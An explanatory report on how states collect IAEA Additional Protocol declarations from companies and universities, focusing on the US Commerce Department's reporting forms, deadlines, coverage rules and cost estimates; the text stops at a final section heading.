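# How states collect Additional Protocol declarations from companies and universities

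## What a state must declare, and why it has to ask companies and universities

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes do not feed weapons. It supplements an older agreement on safeguards, the measures the IAEA uses to do that checking, and widens both what the state must tell the IAEA and where inspectors may go. The older agreements deal mainly with nuclear material, meaning uranium, thorium and plutonium once they are past the ore stage. The Additional Protocol also covers research, manufacturing, mining and trade, much of which goes on in private companies and universities. Before the state can write its declaration to the IAEA, it needs reports from the organisations that do this work, and the protocol leaves it to the state to get them. Governments that agreed to declare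 AI computing power to one another would start from a similar position, since private companies own most of the chips.

The protocol exists because inspectors discovered, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq had run a nuclear weapons programme outside the places the IAEA was inspecting. Inspectors had been checking the material Iraq declared under its safeguards agreement, but those checks could not reveal work at undeclared places. Revelations about North Korea followed soon after. The IAEA found that it could adopt some remedies under its existing powers but needed new legal authority for others. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997, the template for each state's own protocol, sets out that new authority. The IAEA has since held that a state needs a protocol in force before inspectors can give assurance about undeclared material and activities.

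Two protocols based on the template show its wording. The Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998) reproduces the one that thirteen EU states without nuclear weapons signed in 1998. That protocol divides the items between the member states and the European Commission. *Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Government of Japan*, from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), a state research body, contains Japan's protocol, which is easier to read because a single government carries every duty.

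### The items that private bodies hold

Article 2 lists what goes into the declaration. The government has some of this information in its own files, such as its approved plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. Companies, universities and others outside the government hold most of the information for the items below.

| Item in Article 2 | A plain example | What the state declares |
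|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | A university group tests a reprocessing solvent on non-radioactive stand-ins for spent fuel | A general description and the location |
| Listed manufacturing | A factory makes rotor tubes for gas centrifuges | The scale of operations at each location |
| Mines and concentration plants | A company digs uranium ore and mills it into concentrate | Location, operating status, estimated yearly capacity and current production |
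| Uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment | A chemical firm stores thorium compounds for lamp mantles | Quantity, chemical composition and use |
| Trade in listed equipment | A manufacturer ships a reactor coolant pump abroad | What it is, how many, where the buyer will use it, and the export date |

A general description of a research project need not include its results, and a description of the scale of a factory's operations need not include its drawings. Under Japan's protocol, the state reports mine production to the IAEA as a national total and gives the figure for a single mine only if the IAEA asks. Article 2 also obliges the state to amplify or clarify anything it has declared at the IAEA's request, as far as safeguards require. The government may therefore go back to a company that has filed a short report and ask for more.

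The reporting thresholds complicate the collection. A state must describe each location that holds more than ten metric tons of uranium or twenty of thorium in these early forms. It must also add up the stocks at smaller locations that hold more than one ton each, and declare the total if it exceeds the same limits. A firm with two tons of uranium may therefore never be named in the declaration, but its government still has to ask it about its stock to calculate the total. Similarly, several small exports to one country for non-nuclear purposes can add up to a declarable quantity over the year.

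A government already knows more about some items than others. Mines have permits, and exporters of reactor equipment have usually applied for export licences. The IAEA can also check trade declarations by asking the importing state to confirm what the exporting state declared. Research without nuclear material is harder to find, because a laboratory that handles no uranium may need no nuclear licence, so the nuclear regulator may have no file on it. The regulator may also have no file on a metalworking firm with one unusual product line.

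A state must declare to the IAEA every location engaged in the listed manufacturing activities, whoever owns it. This includes a private factory that has never had a government contract. But the protocol binds the state (and, in the EU, the Commission), not the factory's owner. The government therefore needs its own way to oblige companies to report, usually a law or regulation.

### Two duties on research

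For research, ownership matters a good deal. The protocol first narrows the field. Under Article 18, fuel-cycle research means work specifically related to "any process or system development aspect" of:

- converting nuclear material from one chemical form to another
- enrichment
- making nuclear fuel
- reactors
- critical facilities, which are assemblies for studying chain reactions at very low power
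- reprocessing spent fuel
- processing intermediate or high-level waste that contains plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233

Repackaging such waste does not count, nor does conditioning it for storage or disposal without separating elements. The definition also excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, and research on industrial uses of radioisotopes, medical, hydrological and agricultural applications, health and environmental effects, and improved maintenance.

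For universities, the most important exemption is the one for basic science, and it is also likely to cause disputes. A chemist who studies how a molecule binds to metals is doing basic science. If she then designs an extraction column around that molecule for a reprocessing plant, she has probably moved into process development. The protocol has no test for when research stops being basic science, so the chemist, her university or the ministry has to decide.

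If research falls within the definition, the state's duty depends on whether it is involved in the work. The state "shall" declare research that it funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that someone carries out on its behalf, on any of the seven subjects and wherever the work happens. For research without state involvement, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information, and only if the work relates specifically to enrichment, reprocessing or the waste processing described above.

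The two duties leave a large gap. If a start-up designs a new reactor with its investors' money and uses no nuclear material, the research articles do not require the state to declare the work unless the state authorised or controlled it. The same holds for private research on conversion, fuel fabrication and critical facilities. A private group developing a new enrichment method does fall within the weaker duty, but the state still complies if it searched reasonably and missed the group. Research that uses nuclear material falls outside both duties because the older safeguards agreement already covers the material.

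The distinction between state-backed and private research makes sense. Enrichment and reprocessing are the routes to weapons material, so a secret private project in either would matter most, and a government can hardly guarantee that it knows what every laboratory does with its own money. Still, state involvement is an odd measure of risk. A state must declare a publicly funded study of reactor components without qualification, while a private enrichment project may go undeclared because nobody found it.

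The wording also leaves room for interpretation, because Article 18 defines neither "funded" nor "controlled". Does a professor's salary at a state university make her research state-funded, or does it take a grant for the particular project? Does a general operating licence "specifically authorise" each experiment under it? A state has to settle such questions before it can tell a university what to report, though it can avoid some of them by asking private and public bodies for the same information and sorting the answers afterwards.

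The IAEA may also name places outside a nuclear site that it thinks are functionally connected to the site, and ask what goes on there and who does it. The state must make every reasonable effort to answer. A company that does no research could receive such a question because of where it is and what it supplies.

### Deadlines, visits and secrecy

The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, which seems generous only if the government already knows whom to ask. After that, the state sends updates by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year, and if nothing has changed it must say so. This gives the government about four and a half months to collect reports from companies, query the doubtful ones and compile the declaration. The state declares exports of listed equipment every quarter, within sixty days of the quarter's end.

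Under Article 4, the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the declared information, but it may send inspectors on what the protocol calls complementary access, a visit to check for undeclared activity or to settle a question about a declaration. The rules for such a visit depend on where it takes place. A site is the area the state has marked out around a nuclear facility, including the buildings that provide it with essential services. The declaration must include a map of the site and describe every building there, regardless of who occupies it. A location, as used here, is any other place where a declarable activity happens, such as a university laboratory or a factory.

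Inspectors may choose places to visit on a site simply to check that nothing undeclared is there. The same applies to mines and declared stocks of uranium and thorium. They may visit a research laboratory or a factory outside a site only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and the state normally gets a chance to clear it up first. The state receives written notice, with reasons, at least 24 hours ahead, or two hours or less ahead for a place on a site where inspectors are already making another visit. Inside a laboratory or factory, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine production and shipping records relevant to safeguards.

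If the state cannot provide access to such a location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. This matters for private premises, which a government may have no power to open. To protect trade secrets, safety or sensitive information, the state can also ask for managed access, which places agreed limits on what inspectors see. Those limits must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that the location contains nothing undeclared.

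The ban on systematic verification spares companies much disruption, and it makes the quality of the declaration depend heavily on how well the state collects information. Most reports will never lead to a visit from an inspector. If the government overlooks a laboratory, the declaration has no entry for the IAEA to question, so the agency has to find the laboratory by other means, such as a scientific paper or another state's export records.

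Companies also want to know what happens to the information they report. Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff and procedures for breaches. The IAEA's Board of Governors, its executive body of member states, approves the regime and reviews it periodically. These rules bind the IAEA but don't protect a report while a ministry at home holds it, and Article 15 gives companies no claim to compensation if their secrets leak, so each state has to provide those protections itself.

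### Who has accepted a protocol, and on what terms

By June 2026, 146 states had a protocol in force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) listed 143 at the end of 2024. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines joined them in 2025, and Guinea and Somalia in 2026. Consistent with that total, a June 2026 statement to the Board by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*, counted 140 states with both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material. The other six are India and the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

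After signing a protocol, a state must still bring it into force. Japan's took effect only when the government notified the IAEA that it had met its statutory and constitutional requirements, in December 1999, a year after signature. The IAEA list shows that the time between signature and entry into force varied widely. South Korea took more than four and a half years, to February 2004, and the EU's non-nuclear members took about five and a half, to April 2004. The United States signed in June 1998 and brought its protocol into force in January 2009. Domestic politics explains some of those delays, as does the work of giving officials the power to demand reports.

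The six accept different terms because the treaty does not require them to conclude comprehensive safeguards agreements. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017), a report for the US Congress, explains that this requirement applies to treaty members without nuclear weapons. In those states, the declaration helps the IAEA towards its "broader conclusion", the finding that all nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. EEAS counts 75 states with that finding and 63 more still under evaluation. The finding could not apply to a state that openly keeps a weapons programme. The five recognised weapon states have volunteered parts of their civilian industry for safeguards, partly to answer the complaint that inspections would burden only their competitors. India, which never joined the treaty, has an older type of agreement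 that covers particular facilities and materials.

Their protocols differ accordingly, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, describes all six as varying significantly from the model. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament site, the French, British and American protocols provide for complementary access, but the Chinese and Russian ones do not. The United States accepted the model's list of items but reserved a right to leave out activities of direct national security significance. Its companies and universities therefore report to their government every year, although the treaty never obliged the country to accept safeguards.

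## United States: yearly reports to the Commerce Department

The United States signed its Additional Protocol on 12 June 1998, but American companies and universities did not have to report under it until late 2008 because officials first needed a statute and a regulation.

The Senate consented to ratification on 31 March 2004, with conditions. Congress then passed the US Additional Protocol Implementation Act, which the President signed on 18 December 2006. Executive Order 13458, of 4 February 2008, divided the work among federal agencies and authorised the Commerce Department to write regulations. The job within Commerce went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is better known for running export controls. BIS published a draft rule in July 2008 and the final rule on 31 October, which took effect the same day.

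The Bureau of Industry and Security's final rule, *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008), lists the other steps required before the protocol could take effect, which it did in January 2009. The Defense and Energy Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear facilities, had to issue their own regulations. The President also had to certify that the government would meet two Senate conditions on protecting sensitive places.

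The first reports from industry were due on 1 December 2008, at least a month before the protocol took effect. The United States then had 180 days to send the IAEA its first declaration, and BIS could spend all of that time checking and compiling the reports because it already had them. Companies and universities had only about 30 days from the publication of the rule to work out that it applied to them, fill in the forms and get them to Washington.

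### Who collects what

Parts 781 to 783 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of US agency rules, set out the reporting duty. It applies to all persons and locations in the United States, with some exceptions. "Person" includes individuals, companies, universities, state governments and foreign government bodies in the country. A firm may therefore have to report to BIS even if it has never held a licence or dealt with the bureau.

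The exceptions are locations that the NRC regulates and those belonging to the Energy Department, the Defense Department, the CIA and the State Department. Energy and Defense apply their own rules to their locations, including laboratories that contractors run for them. If an agency leases a building to a company that decides for itself what to do there, the building doesn't count as a government location, and the company reports like any other.

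That leaves BIS with four kinds of activity:

- fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material
- the manufacture, assembly or construction of listed equipment
- uranium hard-rock mining and the physical concentration of ore
- imports of listed equipment, when the IAEA asks about them

The NRC handles the same activities at its licensees' locations. It also handles plants that concentrate uranium or thorium chemically, stocks of and trade in material not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, and exports of listed equipment. Some US states license radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC, and the NRC handles their licensees too.

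The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the NRC can both regulate activities on the same campus. According to BIS's *Overview of the U.S. Additional Protocol* (2008), the NRC regulates activities inside a "controlled" or "restricted" area, where a licensee can limit access under the radiation protection rules. BIS regulates activities outside or extending beyond such areas. A university with a licensed research reactor may therefore follow NRC rules for work in the reactor building and BIS rules for a project in the engineering department.

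Responsibility for uranium mines is also split between BIS and the NRC. BIS's rules apply if miners dig the ore out as rock, and the NRC's rules apply if the operator dissolves the uranium underground and pumps the liquid up.

A presidential directive of February 2008 put the Commerce Department in charge of collecting and combining the data from every agency, which spared those who report the confusion of separate forms and addresses for each one. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the national database, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensees send it the same forms as everyone else. For exports, BIS only processes the reports and does not review their substance. Its draft rule had also covered exports, but BIS removed them from the final version so that companies would not wonder which agency was in charge.

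The agencies still keep separate legal authority for their collections. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody can be penalized for ignoring a federal form that lacks a current approval number from the White House budget office, so agencies must renew each approval periodically. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Collection* (2026) announced that the NRC had applied for such a renewal for its collection under the US agreement with the IAEA.

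BIS combines the reports with the other agencies' information, and the agencies review the draft together. They remove anything covered by the national security exclusion, the US right to withhold information about sensitive activities, and the rest goes to the IAEA in Vienna as the US declaration.

### The reporting year

BIS uses six kinds of report. Three follow the calendar, and the others depend on an event.

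| Report | When a body must send it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Report | It has started a reportable activity at a location that has not reported before | 31 January of the following year (1 December 2008 for activities already under way on 31 October 2008) |
| Annual Update Report | It carried on or ended the activity, and something has changed | 31 January |
| No Changes Report | It carried on the activity, and nothing has changed | 31 January |
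| Amended Report | It finds an error, changes its contact details or owner, or has to correct something after an IAEA visit | 30 days |
| Import Confirmation Report | BIS writes to it because the IAEA has asked about an import | 30 days |
| Supplemental Information Report | BIS writes to it because the IAEA wants something in the declaration clarified | 15 days |

The January deadline leaves BIS three and a half months before the declaration is due on 15 May. It also makes the information fairly old. If a laboratory starts a project on 2 January, it need not tell BIS until the end of the following January, and the IAEA may not hear of the project until that May, more than sixteen months after it began. The laboratory must report the project even if it has already ended, because the duty covers all reportable work from the previous year.

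An organization that has stopped its reportable work files one last Annual Update Report and then no longer reports. If the work continues unchanged, it files a No Changes Report, which is a single form, though the current regulation is unclear about which one. Section 783.1 specifies Form AP-16, but the 2008 deadline table and the BIS handbook list the No Changes Report as AP-17 and AP-16 as the sheet for answers that do not fit elsewhere.

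Most events that require an Amended Report are administrative. When a company sells a reportable location, both the seller and the buyer must tell BIS, and they must agree on which of them will report for the year of the sale. BIS needs to know about changes of contact or ownership because the IAEA may give as little as 24 hours' notice of a visit, and BIS must then reach somebody who can let the inspectors in. It does not forward these changes to the IAEA.

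BIS keeps routine paperwork down for importers by writing to an American buyer only if the IAEA asks the United States to confirm a shipment that another country has declared. Exporters, however, report every quarter. The handbook's timetable gives them 15 days after the quarter ends, which leaves the government 45 of the 60 days that the protocol allows it.

Corrections work less well than the table suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded in a proposed rule, *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2021), that it generally could not process Amended Reports in time for the yearly declaration. The agencies review the data together only once a year, and BIS did not consider it practical to send corrections to the IAEA separately afterwards. So even if a company corrects a mistake within 30 days, as the law requires, the IAEA may keep using the uncorrected entry, presumably until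 the next annual update.

### What goes on the forms

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Report Handbook for Locations* contains seventeen forms, numbered AP-1 to AP-17, with instructions on the back of each. Sites of nuclear facilities that the IAEA has selected for safeguards use a parallel set, AP-A to AP-Q. Few organizations need more than three or four forms.

Every full report starts with forms AP-1 and AP-2. On AP-1, a responsible official certifies that the information is true and complete to the best of their knowledge. On AP-2, the reporting organization gives a street address, the location's latitude and longitude, and the names of at least two people who can arrange an IAEA visit. Their telephone numbers must reach a live person at any hour, and BIS does not accept voicemail or an answering service. This may well be the most awkward requirement for a small university laboratory.

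The body then adds a form for each activity.

| Form | Who uses it | Main facts required |
|---|---|---|
| AP-3 | Those doing fuel-cycle research with federal involvement | Project title and dates, building or room, fuel-cycle stage, level of development, short description and aim, the federal agency involved, other sponsors and collaborators |
| AP-4 | Those doing research on enrichment, reprocessing or certain waste processing without federal involvement | The same facts, except for the federal agency |
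| AP-5 | Makers of listed equipment and materials | A code for one of 15 activities, building or room, approximate production in the past year |
| AP-6 | Operators of hard-rock uranium mines and of plants that concentrate ore physically | Type of operation, operating status, yearly capacity, actual production |

Much of the reporting consists of ticking boxes. A researcher using AP-3 or AP-4 marks the fuel-cycle stage and then a level such as "conceptual design", "experimental" or "prototype". The description of the work can be one line, like the handbook's example, "design and testing of an induction-coil nuclear fuel pellet sintering oven". Each project needs its own form, but if nothing about a project has changed since last year, the researcher ticks a box near the top and skips the rest.

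Manufacturers disclose even less. AP-5 has no space for drawings, customers or prices, and manufacturers round the production figure. In the handbook's examples, 27 items becomes 30 and 15,782 becomes 16,000.

BIS said in the 2008 rule that it had tried to collect only what the United States must declare, but the list of sponsors and collaborators on the research forms fits that claim poorly. The protocol requires a general description of the research and its location, while BIS also requires a laboratory to give the name and address of every other sponsor and partner, including foreign ones. The extra detail might help BIS notice that two partners have reported the same project, or that one has not reported it, but the handbook gives no reason for collecting it.

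The mining form, AP-6, classifies mines differently from the regulation. The regulation's categories are "operating", "suspended" (stopped but able to restart) and "closed-down" (unable to restart). The form's categories are "operating", "closed-down" and "decommissioned", and it uses "closed-down" for a mine that has stopped but has not been fully dismantled. An idle but workable mine is therefore "suspended" under the regulation and "closed-down" on the form. This matters a little because, under the regulation, owners report a closed-down mine only once.

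### Four cases under the current text

The regulation has hardly changed since 2008. The government's online edition, eCFR's *§ 783.1 Reporting requirements*, still had the original wording on 7 August 2026, including the instructions for reports due in December 2008. The four cases below follow that text.

Suppose the Energy Department gives a university a grant to design a furnace for fuel pellets, and the engineers test it on a ceramic containing no uranium, thorium or plutonium. The university must report the project on form AP-3 because fuel fabrication is one of the seven subjects in the definition of fuel-cycle research, designing a furnace for it is process development, and federal money pays for the work. The report, with AP-1 and AP-2 attached, is due by 31 January of the year after the project began. If the university paid for the furnace from its endowment, with no federal authorisation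 or control, it would not have to report, because the duty to report research without federal involvement does not cover fuel fabrication. If the engineers switched to uranium, the project would fall under the controls on nuclear material instead of this part of the rules.

For example, a start-up funded entirely by investors to develop lasers for enriching uranium must report on AP-4, even if it has so far tested its optics without uranium. On the form, it ticks "enrichment" and then "laser". If it also builds laser systems of the kind on the manufacturing list, it adds AP-5. If it received a federal research contract for the project, it would report the project on AP-3 instead of AP-4.

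American law is stricter than the protocol, which requires only "every reasonable effort" on private research of this sort. Under the regulation, the company "must" complete the form, and the same wording applies to federally funded work.

A company designing a new reactor with private money does not have to report its research, as long as it uses no nuclear material and the government does not authorise or control the work. AP-4 has no box for reactors. The company must report the design on AP-3 if it wins a federal grant, and must report on AP-5 if it starts manufacturing control rods, which are on that form's list. The protocol does not require reports on private reactor research of this kind, and the United States has not chosen to ask for them, although the protocol would allow it to.

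It is unclear what "authorised" means in this case, because BIS copied the word from the protocol without defining it. This matters little for the laser company, which would file a report under either reading and only use a different form. For the reactor company, the meaning determines whether it has to report at all, so a careful company with any kind of government permit would ask BIS.

A purely theoretical physics paper is the easiest of the four cases. A physicist who calculates how neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei has nothing to report, because the regulation excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, whoever pays for it. Whether she publishes the result makes no difference, because the duty to report depends on the research activity.

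Some theoretical work is reportable, however. According to the handbook, reportable research includes computer modelling that carries basic knowledge into a fuel-cycle application, and "theoretical analysis" is one of the levels that a researcher can tick on AP-3. If the same physicist used a federal grant to model the core of a particular new reactor, she would probably have to report. In effect, BIS asks whether the work applies basic knowledge to one of the seven subjects, a test that the protocol lacks. Applying the test still takes judgement, because a general-purpose code for simulating neutrons may have dozens of uses, and its author may not know which of them comes first.

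### How a body learns that it must report

The regulation makes the owner, operator or senior manager of a location responsible for its reports. At a university, that person may be an administrator who works outside the laboratory and has no particular reason to connect a chemistry professor's separation process with nuclear safeguards, and the professor may never have heard of BIS.

Before the Commerce Department issued the rule, one of its offices studied how many organisations the BIS and NRC rules would cover. Together with the NRC's reviews of its licensees, the study pointed to 119 locations and 10 sites. Most of the organisations were universities, fuel makers and utilities, mining and milling companies, or firms doing research and manufacturing.

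The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also published short bulletins. One of them, *U.S. Additional Protocol and Nuclear Fuel Cycle-related Research and Development Activities* (2008), explicitly named colleges and universities and explained in two pages which research counted. The handbook has a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you operate a uranium or thorium concentration plant?", each leading to a form. BIS staff answer questions by telephone, and in 2008 the bureau offered free visits to help companies prepare for IAEA inspectors.

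If a body is still unsure, it can request an activity determination by writing to BIS with its name, address and contact details and a description of the work detailed enough for BIS to judge. BIS must reply in writing within ten business days, but if the description lacks enough detail, it returns the request and says what is missing. If a body submits a report that contains nothing the rule requires, BIS does not process it. BIS explains its decision to the sender and keeps a copy of that explanation, but no record of the report.

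All of these aids depend on somebody at the company or university suspecting that the rule might apply. The NRC has less of this problem because it has a list of its licensees and can write to them. The handbook mentions an NRC letter notifying licensees of the reporting requirements, and says the NRC will tell those with safeguards-exempted material that they must report it. BIS has no such list of everyone who does fuel-cycle research without nuclear material.

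Its closest substitute is the compliance review, in which BIS writes to an organisation to ask about its research, manufacturing or mining. The organisation has 30 days to answer, with one possible extension of up to 30 more. Failure to reply can lead to an investigation. In 2008 BIS planned on about 25 such requests a year, which is a reasonable number for checking the records of around a hundred known organisations but a small number for finding unknown ones among the country's universities and machine shops.

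When BIS consulted the public on the draft rule, it received comments from one respondent, whose site turned out to fall under the NRC. The companies and universities under BIS may have had no objections, since the forms are short and the expected costs were low, or they may equally have missed the notice.

In 2008 BIS expected 129 organisations to report each year, but by 2021 it put the number at about 100. The first estimate may have been too high, some organisations may have given up nuclear work, or some may never have reported. The later figure is based only on reports BIS received, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. For activities in 2019, BIS counted 308 forms: about 115 from locations under its own rules, 85 from NRC locations and 108 from NRC sites.

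### The electronic system that BIS proposed in 2021

Until at least the end of 2021, companies sent BIS paper forms by fax, post or courier. BIS staff manually drafted the declaration from these forms, coordinated it with the other agencies and delivered it to the IAEA. On 29 December 2021, BIS proposed replacing the paper forms with a website it had already developed, the Additional Protocol Reporting System.

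Each company or university would have had to appoint an account administrator, who would have registered online and waited for BIS to verify their credentials. The administrator could then have let colleagues draft and submit reports. Reports would have required the same information as before, but users could have copied material from earlier reports and updated their own contact details, which BIS expected to save time and reduce errors. Online reporting would have been compulsory only for those who report under the BIS rules, while NRC licensees could have chosen to report online or on paper.

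In the same proposal, BIS sought to delete the expired instructions for 2008 and to define mines as "operating", "closed-down" or "decommissioned", the terms now on AP-6. It also sought to abolish the Amended Report. Companies would instead have sent corrections on the form for supplemental information, still within 30 days. This would have kept the bureau's own records current, but the underlying problem would have remained because the agencies would still have reviewed the data only once a year.

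The comment period closed in February 2022, and the proposal then stalled. *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), in the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, listed it at the final rule stage, the last step before publication, in December 2024. The same publication's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) listed it at the same stage nine months later. BIS had not put the change into force by 7 August 2026, when the online regulation still contained the passages that the proposal would have deleted.

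This unfinished reform probably caused the mismatch over mines by changing the vocabulary on the form but not in the law. Companies and universities still did not have the website in July 2026. On its *U.S. Additional Protocol* page, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked them to print their forms and mail them to Room 4515 at the Commerce Department in Washington.

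## United States: what the reports cost companies and universities

BIS estimates that the average company or university location outside a nuclear site spends less than a working day a year on the forms it mails to Washington. The bureau expected a much heavier burden when it wrote the rule in 2008. Both estimates are based on a few companies' guesses about draft forms, and neither includes the time an organisation spends finding out whether the rule applies to it.

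### The 2008 forecast

BIS had two legal reasons to estimate the cost of the reports. The White House budget office requires an estimate of the hours a federal form will take before approving it, and an agency that imposes a rule on many small businesses must either show that the cost is modest or analyse it in detail. For the second requirement, BIS assumed that every affected organisation was small, although it thought most had more than 500 employees.

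The forecast started from the Commerce Department study that had pointed to 119 locations and 10 sites. *Additional Protocol Report Forms*, a justification the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed with the budget office in 2014, explains how the study began. Officials first met the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, which could give only "very rough parameters" of who would be affected. The officials then drew up a survey list from three publications: a contractor's cost estimate from 2000, a federal report on the uranium industry in 2002, and a preliminary survey of fuel-cycle research by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2003. BIS considered the result the best estimate possible without collecting data from everyone. But a list made this way is likely to miss organisations that nobody had yet connected with nuclear work.

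For those 129 bodies, the Bureau of Industry and Security forecast the following yearly burden in its 2008 rule.

| Task | Hours | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing and sending reports | 2,161 | $96,467 | $37.20 an hour plus 20% overhead |
| Hosting IAEA inspectors | 1,153 | $32,070 | Two visits of about 576 hours each |
| Answering compliance reviews | 43 | $1,897 | 25 requests of 1.7 hours each |
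| Storing records | none | $8,708 | 1.5 square feet of office space per body |
| Total | 3,357 | $139,142 | |

BIS divided the total by 129 and got an average of $1,079 per body, which it called a small percentage of a typical small firm's revenue. But a body that received no visit would have paid about $815, and the two that were visited would each have paid roughly $16,000 more.

The 576 hours for a single visit equal more than 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, while the average organization would have spent about 17 hours on a whole year's reports. BIS valued the visit hours at about $28 each and the reporting hours at nearly $45, and gave no reason for the difference. At the higher rate, a visit would have cost almost $26,000.

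IAEA inspectors made two visits to NRC locations in 2010. For each one, three employees spent a day preparing and a day with the inspectors, a total of 48 staff hours per visit. This was a twelfth of the forecast, and BIS adopted the new figure for later years. Two visits are a small sample, and neither was to a location under BIS's own rules. Even at 48 hours, a visit takes about five times as much staff time as the average body's yearly forms.

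### Why 82 bodies became 500 "respondents"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) renews its approval from the budget office about every three years and publishes new totals each time. The next renewal is due around the end of 2026. BIS's *Proposed Information Collection; Comment Request; Additional Protocol Report Forms* (2014) estimated 500 respondents and 844 hours a year. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (August 2023) kept the 500 respondents and raised the hours to 920. A second notice with the same title, published that December, raised the respondents to 549 and left the hours unchanged.

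In these notices, "respondents" had come to mean mostly forms rather than reporting bodies, so the number of reporting bodies appears to have quadrupled since the 2008 rule. The 500 respondents in 2014 were 488 forms, two IAEA visits and ten compliance reviews. Only 74 locations and eight sites had sent in those forms, for activities in 2010. Exports accounted for 169 of the forms because exporters report every quarter.

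The figure of 549 is harder to explain, because the tables in BIS's supporting document for the 2023 renewal, again called *Additional Protocol Report Forms*, add up to only 308 forms. The tables show no export forms, so exports may account for part of the gap. BIS attributes the 308 forms to activities in 2022, but it had reported the same number of each form for 2019, so it probably reused the old tables.

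| | 2008 forecast | 2014 filing | 2023 filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations and sites reporting | 129 | 82 | 74 |
| "Respondents" | 156 | 500 | 549 |
| Hours on forms | 2,161 | 731 | 920 |
| Hours on visits and reviews | 1,196 | 113 | not counted |

The number of reporting organisations is uncertain. In 2023, BIS used 74 when it added up the hours and 100 when it worked out the cost of storing records. An organisation can also have more than one location. The 37 locations that sent contact forms under BIS's rules sent only 14 certifications between them, which suggests that one official often signed for several locations.

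BIS's estimate of the hours spent on forms rose from 731 to 920 between the two filings because of mistakes in its arithmetic. Sites must describe each building on a separate form. Two sites had told BIS that this took them 180 and 132 minutes per building, an average of 156. But BIS's table multiplies the number of buildings by 360 minutes, apparently because somebody copied a column from the table for locations, where the same row is for a research form. The number of building forms rose from 23 to 74, so the error grew too. In the 2023 filing, BIS also counted 55 hours, instead of nine, for the sites' eleven contact forms.

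The totals, corrected with BIS's own times per form, are about 655 hours in the 2014 filing and 627 in the 2023 filing. The hours for companies and universities outside nuclear sites fell more, from 561 to 390, or about six hours per location.

The 2014 and August 2023 notices both gave the total yearly cost to the public as $5,400, but that sum covers only the office space for filing cabinets. BIS valued the time separately, at $43,642 in the 2014 filing, using the salary of a mid-level federal employee. By the end of 2023, it had lowered its estimate of the storage cost to $674 after finding that a report averaged about 25 pages.

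### Seven answers behind every estimate

Before the rule took effect, the Commerce Department wrote to nine companies and organisations it had chosen, enclosing draft forms and instructions, and asked how long each form would take. Seven replied, and all the estimates of the hours spent on the forms come from that one letter. BIS was still using the answers in 2023, although dozens of organisations had by then been completing the real forms for more than a decade.

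Few of the seven gave times for the forms that describe nuclear work. Two estimated the research form, one at eight hours and the other at four, and BIS used the average, six hours. Three estimated the manufacturing form, one at four hours, another at three hours and the third at ten minutes. An average of such different answers doesn't tell a manufacturer much about how long its own form is likely to take.

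At those averages, a university with one federally funded project would need about seven hours, six for the project and a little over one for the certification and contact forms. A manufacturer with one product line would need about three and a half hours, and a mine about two and a half. These estimates could be too high for organisations whose work hasn't changed. BIS counts six hours for every research form, even though a researcher with nothing new to report can tick a box and skip most of it.

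In both filings, research forms make up about two-thirds of the hours that BIS attributes to locations under its own rules. When the Commerce Department asked the public in 2002 what the protocol might cost, NEI predicted that research would be affected most because, as far as it knew, the government had never tabulated such work. The association did "not foresee significant burdens on industry" and expected only a minor effect on uranium companies, which already sent production figures to the Energy Department.

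Mining companies have to report similar facts several times. The Energy Department collects uranium production figures, and the federal mine safety agency collects mines' names, addresses and operating status every quarter. BIS concluded that it could not rely on either source, mainly because neither covers mines that have closed for good. Individual US states hold some of the other information. A mining company therefore already has most of the facts but must put them into another format for BIS.

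For 2010, BIS received only four forms reporting enrichment, reprocessing or waste research without federal involvement, and the later tables show only one for the whole country. The recorded cost of this duty is therefore close to zero. The low count could mean that hardly anyone does such work privately, or that some who do have never heard of the form.

The government spends far more on the system than the reporting bodies do. In 2023 BIS put the yearly federal cost at $1,087,203, which paid for one full-time NRC employee, two part-time Commerce employees and $800,000 of system maintenance and support. At the 2014 rate, the 920 hours come to about $48,000, less than 5% of the federal cost. BIS expected to open the electronic reporting system to the public by the end of 2024 but missed that date.

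### Why NRC licensees appear to pay so much more

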